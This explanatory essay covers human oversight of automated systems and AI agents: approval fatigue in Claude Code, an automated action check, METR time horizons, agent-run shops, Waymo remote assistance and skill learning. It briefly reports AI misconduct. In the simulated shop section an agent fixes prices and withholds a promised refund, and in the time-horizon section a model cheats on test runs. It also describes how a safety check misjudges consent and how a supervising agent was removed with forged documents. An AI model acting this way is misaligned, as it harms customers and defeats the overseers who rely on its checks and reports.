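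Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, and the later court case supports her argument. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. They charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). A prosecutor told the judge that the operator had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer said that, with no second employee in the car, a crash had only been a matter of time.

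The operator was at fault, though. Unlike the staff at Three Mile Island, she could see what she needed to, and she had time to brake. But the criminal law held only her responsible for a failure that many people at Uber had helped to cause. Uber's managers knew, or could easily have found out, that people are poor at this kind of monitoring. In the year before the crash, they had disciplined 18 other operators for using their phones.

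### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

A person who must approve each action has an advantage over one who only watches, because the machine waits for approval and the person doesn't have to react within two seconds. But if requests come often enough, people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of this, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the company's coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that can block an agent's actions.

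The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
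| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the person to the check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, though even such inattentive reviewers might have been expected to catch about 16, or 13.6%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands the check misses are also harder for people to spot, which makes a person much less useful as a second reviewer.

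The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check did not get worse. The testers' decline closely resembles the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But when the agent presents a plan for the whole job, they reject 39%. Many of those rejections probably happen because the user wanted something else, not because the plan was dangerous, but they still show that people exercise judgement over a proposal that they can understand and that matters to them. This may partly explain why experienced users move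 from approving individual steps to interrupting when something looks wrong. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

There are reasons to doubt that the 13.6% is a general measure of human review. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with a real database. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to make it the default. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe. But in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he points to the 11% of commands that the check missed and asks for more independent confirmation of the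 broader security claims.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. The rate matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% means the check will block about 40 harmless actions for every dangerous one.

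Among real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Ben Green's objection

If people are this poor at supervising machines, laws that require them to do it may be harmful. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people cannot perform many of the functions these policies assign them. He argues that the requirement then gives a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that an official will correct it, and when the official fails to, the blame shifts from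 the agency to the official, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions, so the law should require them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four: enough power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The Tempe operator could brake and could see the road, but she had stopped paying attention. The operator who only presses a button when a light goes on lacks the information. This reply does more to meet Green's demand for evidence than to rebut him, since an agency could test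 for each condition before relying on an overseer.

One can also defend human review as a right of appeal. Someone refused a benefit can tell an official about an illness missing from the algorithm's data. The official then has new information and a reason to look closely, unlike a clerk who approves hundreds of decisions a day. Green's criticism is much weaker against this kind of review.

The evidence on people's performance is mixed. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in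 the Netherlands and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women had better results. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI marked suspicious areas and cut the number of readings by 44% by sending only the riskiest scans to two readers. The trial is a good example of a machine directing human attention to the cases that need it most, but it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so we cannot tell how much the radiologists added.

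Review therefore seems most likely to help when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, and has few enough decisions and enough time to think about each one. Reviewers also need practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

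Uber adopted several such measures when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second employee back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and installed a camera system that alerted operators when they looked away for several seconds. Operators still had to watch, but they were no longer the only safeguard.

Organisations can also measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. Airport security systems add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans to check whether staff notice them, and a company could similarly plant harmless test commands among an agent's requests. Bainbridge warned against making the machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A planted test avoids this loss of trust if reviewers learn straight away that it was a test.

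### Handing the review to another machine

Auto mode gives most of the reviewing to a second AI model. As Anthropic describes the original design, this model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it toward a bad decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about it. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to the user. Letting the agent try alternatives first spares people most of the false alarms, which would otherwise bring back approval fatigue.

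A user who hands over the review in this way is no longer in the loop for each action, but may have gained control in the sense that matters for the tracking condition. Being in the loop did little to help the testers who approved a dangerous command. Suppose a user tells the system never to touch the customer database. If the check enforces that rule as firmly on the two-hundredth command as on the first, the user's wishes influence the agent more than they did when the user was clicking "approve" without reading.

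That holds only as far as the check correctly identifies what the user wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly recognised the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the model would take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. When a person approves a command, it is at least clear that somebody agreed to it, whereas a second machine has to infer consent and may infer more than the user gave.

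The user also shares control with whoever wrote the check. Anthropic supplies the instructions, which are fixed, and more than twenty default rules about what to block, which users can change. Users who keep the defaults, as developers mostly do with AutoGen, have let Anthropic decide which commands are too dangerous. That may be a sensible choice, but the company should then answer for those decisions.

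Somebody still has to test the check itself, and rare faults are even harder to find here. If the check wrongly allows one action in 1,000, a person would have to inspect about 3,000 allowed actions at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one mistake. At 50 a week, that takes more than a year. Planted commands are a much faster test, because the person knows in advance which ones the check should block. But they only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. The check and the person may also share blind spots, since both let through the 110 commands.

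For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Users who have left everything else to auto mode will have little recent practice at reviewing, so they need time to work out what the agent has been doing before they decide.

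## How much do machines do today without human help?

How much machines can do without help is a separate question from how much people let them do. NASA gave its early Mars rovers less freedom than they could have used, while a programmer who switches off every permission check may give a coding agent more than it can handle. Tests in which nobody assists the machine measure what it can do alone, and records of ordinary use measure what people let it do.

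### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do alone is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires to finish each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has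 no reliable times, it uses estimates.

The agent then tries each task several times by itself, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, which makes the step from one hour to two as large as the step from ten to twenty. If *h* is the 50% time horizon and *t* the length of a task, the fitted odds of success are

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

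where *p* is the chance of success and *b* sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *b* is 1 and the 50% horizon is two hours. The odds are even on a two-hour task, two to one on a one-hour task and four to one on a half-hour task. Odds of four to one are an 80% chance, so this model's 80% horizon is half an hour.

The original study found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older pace. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that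 growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated.

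Multiplying task length by a given factor also does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but the newest models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes.

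### What a 27-hour horizon means

METR's 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI spends on it, so it does not mean that an agent can run unattended for 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked ten times as fast would need less than three hours for a task that takes a person 27. A long run also doesn't require a long horizon, since a program that does sums in the background can run for weeks. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be split among a thousand people. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

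The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could identify the first group in advance could hand over those tasks with little worry, but knowing that a task would take a person two hours isn't enough to identify its group.

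For its comparison, METR times professionals who have never seen the project before. An experienced team member who knows the code might do the same work in much less time.

### Tidy tasks and half-reliable agents

Critics of the measure mostly object that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, while much paid work involves unclear aims, other people, and results that no program can score. METR accepts much of this criticism. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons. METR expects horizons across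 all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

That reply supports the trend more than the number. Even the trend may be less general than it looks, because the three measures on which Epoch AI, a research group, detects an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and models are therefore easier to train. METR's newer tests include tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation of an AI model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

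Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmark results and everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores with the companies' own data on the work their staff delegate to agents. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares like models with like, and the 26.7-hour figure was converted from a different index, not measured by METR. Some of the delegated work may also be impossible or badly described, whereas people had completed most of METR's tasks. Still, these differences are unlikely to account for all of a thirtyfold gap.

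The time horizon depends on the success rate chosen. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. On that evidence, the 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI is a couple of hours, over ten times the 80% horizon. The agents' success also seems to depend heavily on the kind of work, as well as its length. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs the models.

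The other common objection is about reliability, since few employers would keep someone who failed at half of what they attempted. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to be similar, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That may be right, but the 99% horizon would still be much shorter than the 50% one. On the simple curve above, with *b* equal to 1, a 99% chance of success means odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the 99% horizon is about 16 minutes. If horizons kept growing tenfold a year, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach 27 hours.

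How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failure. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent three times and keep the attempt that passes, but nobody can do that with an email to a customer.

### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use found that most unsupervised stretches are short. The median turn of Claude Code, or one stretch of work before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic guesses that it fell because an influx of new users changed the mix of users and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

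People gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The two findings are consistent because a person who approves every step can correct the agent at the next prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). So experienced users were still watching at least some of the time, but the figures do not measure how many mistakes they missed.

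Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops occurred because it lacked a password or other access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. These stops are a useful safeguard, but they depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

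In a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. That figure is an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none and hardly ever missed it where it existed. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, compared with 87% on minimally complex ones, such as editing a line of code. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

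### Does permission lag behind ability?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The five hours refers to how long a person would take, and an agent seven times as fast would finish the same task in about 43 minutes. The figures are therefore compatible with no overhang, at least for the users who give Claude the most autonomy.

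The other evidence is better, though not conclusive. The longest turns grew steadily longer, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that people were gradually learning to trust abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a product that changes every day could also produce the smooth trend, and staff may have intervened less because better models needed less help. The overhang is plausible for programming, where tests often reveal mistakes, but much less certain for law or medicine, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it.

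The study also covers a single company's models over a few months, and software engineering accounts for almost half of the actions by customers' agents. Counting actions gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps. A Claude model classified the records because privacy rules kept people from reading them.

Later figures point to much more freedom. Anthropic found that by August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. In June, nearly half of active users of its command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A separate Anthropic report on sessions up to April 2026 put average use at 20 hours a week.

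On 14 August Anthropic stopped requiring approval of each action by default for individual and team subscribers. New sessions now begin in auto mode, which uses the automated check that outperformed 1,053 human testers. In late October the company extended this default to most of its Claude apps. Users who keep the default settings have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Some customers go further. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and engineers review the finished code in the morning. No published figure shows how the longest turns have changed since February, so the size of any remaining overhang is unknown.

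### Paid freelance projects

A turn of Claude Code usually covers only part of a job, while the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whole jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark as 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, game development and video animation. The AI agent gets the brief and the files and must deliver the finished product without help. Human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

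When the index began, the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5%. In July 2026 The Decoder reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, about 39 projects, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The newest models may well do better. The score is still useful to compare with METR's, because the projects are close in length to the tasks that the best public models now complete half the time. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours each. A few very long projects may pull that average up, but a large part of the gap between the two success rates must come from the nature of the work, which includes 3D models and films that have to look acceptable to a client.

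Even if a machine earned a perfect score, people would still have work to do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects being scored are well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone has already talked to the client, worked out what the client wants and collected the files.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for its employees. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard. An agent that completes two-thirds of a report or a chart may save its author time, but a colleague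 still has to find what is missing and supply it.

### Shops run by an AI agent

Unlike a project with a deadline, running a business tests whether an agent can manage its affairs for weeks while other people try to take advantage of it. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes on its finances and dealt with customers by text message.

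The agent did parts of the job well, such as finding suppliers of unusual products. But it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. People also did more of the work than the arrangement suggested. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, posed as the wholesalers.

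A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, including records of customers and of what each item had cost. Weekly losses mostly stopped. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less, since it granted requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. People still caught some serious errors. The agents were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee mentioned that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

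Anthropic's staff had tried to trick their shop, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* were harder on the version in their newsroom. They persuaded it to cut its prices to zero, and forged board documents to remove the agent that was supposed to supervise it. The shop gave away a games console and ended more than $1,000 in debt. A newsroom where people are trying to trick the shopkeeper is a much harsher environment than any of METR's tasks.

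More capable models have since done far better in Andon Labs' simulated version of the business. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year, partly by fixing prices with competitors and by promising a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The early shops needed people because the agent was gullible and disorganised, whereas the owner of this one would need to watch for profitable misconduct, which they could not detect from the accounts alone.

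### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of a physical machine that works among the public without an operator. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs cars at level 4 of the SAE scale, which means they need no driver within a set area and under set conditions. The passenger chooses the destination. The car detects the vehicles and people around it, predicts where they will go, and chooses its speed, its lane and when to turn. The company decides where and in what weather the service operates.

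When a car cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question to a remote member of staff, who sees its camera views. At a building site, for example, the question might be which lane is closed. The staff member can answer or propose a path, and the car then decides whether the suggestion is safe to follow. Waymo says that these staff do not steer the cars remotely, and that a car does not wait for an answer if it works out what to do in the meantime. This nearly reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person decides whether to follow a machine's advice.

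In February 2026 Waymo told the American senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. With the whole fleet on the road, they could give each car at most about 1.4 minutes of attention an hour on average. With half the fleet on the road, the limit would be 2.8 minutes. Cruise, a rival that suspended its service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

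Ratios like these depend on the cars needing help at different times, as they usually do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But some cars still sent operators requests for confirmation, the requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service.

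Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel by September 2025, and by early 2026 they were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. The company reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer with any injury. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, but they published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. The advantage is too large to disappear under ordinary disagreements about method. There is not yet enough driving to compare deaths with confidence, because American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean only one or two over 127 million miles.

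The cars can have a low crash rate and still break traffic rules. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its fleet's software because cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights.

Besides remote assistants, the staff includes people who clean and charge the cars and collect those that get stuck. In early 2026 Waymo was also paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers had left open, because the cars could not drive off with a door open.

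## Can machines acquire skills nobody programmed into them?

Waymo's engineers did not write a rule for every street, but they chose driving as the goal and trained and tested the cars before letting them carry passengers. A machine is harder to control if it can pick up abilities that its makers neither planned nor tested.

A skill is a reliable ability to do some kind of task, including cases the machine has not encountered before. It is new if the machine could not do the task earlier. A skill can easily count as unprogrammed, because no programmer writes out the steps a language model follows to summarise a contract. It is more useful to ask who chose the goal, who supplied the feedback and whether the skill lasts.

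Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described an early case in 1959. He gave a program the rules of checkers, a list of features of a position that might matter, and a goal, by fixing in advance that having more pieces was good. He left the program to work out how much weight each feature should carry. It got its feedback by looking a few moves ahead. If the position it expected to reach scored differently from the current one, it changed the weights to bring the current position's score closer to the later one. After practising against a copy of itself for eight to ten hours, it could play better than Samuel. The program kept its weights, so the skill lasted, but it could not use them for any other game.

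### Learning within one conversation

A language model can learn from the text in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Google's researchers tested this with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. They gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and it translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

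People chose the goal and supplied the book, and the model lost the skill when the text was gone. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long task the software has to drop or condense the older parts, and the model can lose a lesson it learned earlier.

### Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In much simplified form, it is the average, over a range of tasks, of

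(*S* × *D*) / (*P* + *E*)

where *S* is the skill the system reaches, *D* is how far the task goes beyond what it has already met, *P* is the relevant knowledge it started with, and *E* is the experience it needed. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same new game, so that *S* × *D* is 1 for both, and both start with 10 units of knowledge. One needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 90. They score 1/20 and 1/100, so the first is five times as intelligent on this task.

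Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large AI model. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, approximates them with 135 small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. They rely only on basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, which roughly equalises *P*. To measure *E*, ARC Prize counts the player's actions and ignores the reasoning between them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score squares a model's efficiency relative to people. A model that needs 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 is half as efficient and gets a quarter of the credit.

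When the test came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.37%. By July, GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%.

Some of the increase is due to better memory software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also needed its provider's setup to reach 100%. How well a model learns within a task therefore depends heavily on what the surrounding software lets it remember. Still, even 62.7% is far higher than the scores from March.

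ARC Prize gives people a score of 100% because people solved every game between them, but most individuals would score less. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 participants. Chollet, posting online as fchollet, wrote that ten people saw each game and that between two and eight of them, usually at least five, finished every level. The forum writer momom2 objected in *momom2's shortform* that this scoring guarantees people a high mark and hides any performance better than theirs. The objection was reasonable in March, but the later comparison of actions largely resolves it. With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

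Astra also made up its own notation for the games. In one, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3", which meant lengthening a coloured mechanism to a certain size. Nobody taught it this shorthand, and the hidden rules of each game were new to it.

On this test, the best models learn unfamiliar games with less practice than people do. The comparison is less clear by Chollet's full definition, because a model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before it makes its first move. It is hard to settle whether that text makes the games easier and so should count as prior experience. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as a general intelligence, and points out that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, in which the same action always has the same effect.

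### Notes and saved programs

A skill can outlast a conversation if the model writes it down. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, did this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The software described the player's surroundings and possessions to the language model GPT-4, which proposed a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and wrote a program to carry it out. The game returned the result and any error messages, and GPT-4 revised the program. In a separate call, GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager saved the program in a library, and later programs could reuse it as a single step.

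In 160 rounds of this, Voyager collected 63 different kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. The number of items fell by 93% when the researchers replaced its chosen tasks with random ones. The model chose its immediate goals, but its instructions set the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible. It sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which the game does not have. GPT-4 had also seen a lot of text about Minecraft in training, so it is hard to say how much Voyager learned by playing.

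To avoid this problem, Epoch AI chose an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, for its EBR-bench test. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. A model plays the same opening section repeatedly and keeps notes, and only its last two attempts count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found in July that three leading models did not improve, even over 30 attempts. They kept making the same tactical mistake. Damage takes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and random play loses 3.5, while two of the models still lost 2.1. The models also tried few different decks, although 80% of their attempts were purely for learning.

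The results improved within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten attempts with its score when it has only two and must do well immediately. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts. The comparison with people is approximate because Epoch AI could not have the same person start from scratch twice, once with two attempts and once with ten. It instead compared people's last two attempts with their first two, which may exaggerate how much they learned.

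GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts at the game by exploiting one overpowered card, Epoch AI reports. The card let it avoid most of the damage and travel that make the game difficult. Epoch AI then banned the card, although the best human player had used it too. Astra had learned something its testers had not intended, but they wanted to measure whether models could learn the whole game, and one trick was little evidence of that.

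Notes have an advantage over human memory, because another copy of the model can read them straight away. But they work only if the model writes them well. Auditors who examined the test in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Some skills may also be hard to put into words, such as judging the exact pressure needed to fold a shirt.

Learning after release also weakens safety testing. Epoch AI points out that if a model can learn unfamiliar tasks while in use, it may gain dangerous abilities it lacked when its developer tested it.

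### Why training erases old skills

Further training changes the model's weights, so the result lasts, and every copy of the new weights has it.

In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many skills, so an adjustment that helps with one can damage another. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the first. They called this catastrophic interference, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting.

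Mixing old examples into the new training prevents much of this forgetting, but a developer would then have to retrain the model on large amounts of old material every time it learned something. This is a large part of why continual learning, in which a system keeps learning during use without losing what it knew, is still difficult. Networks that change too easily forget what they have learned, but making them resist change also prevents them from learning new things.

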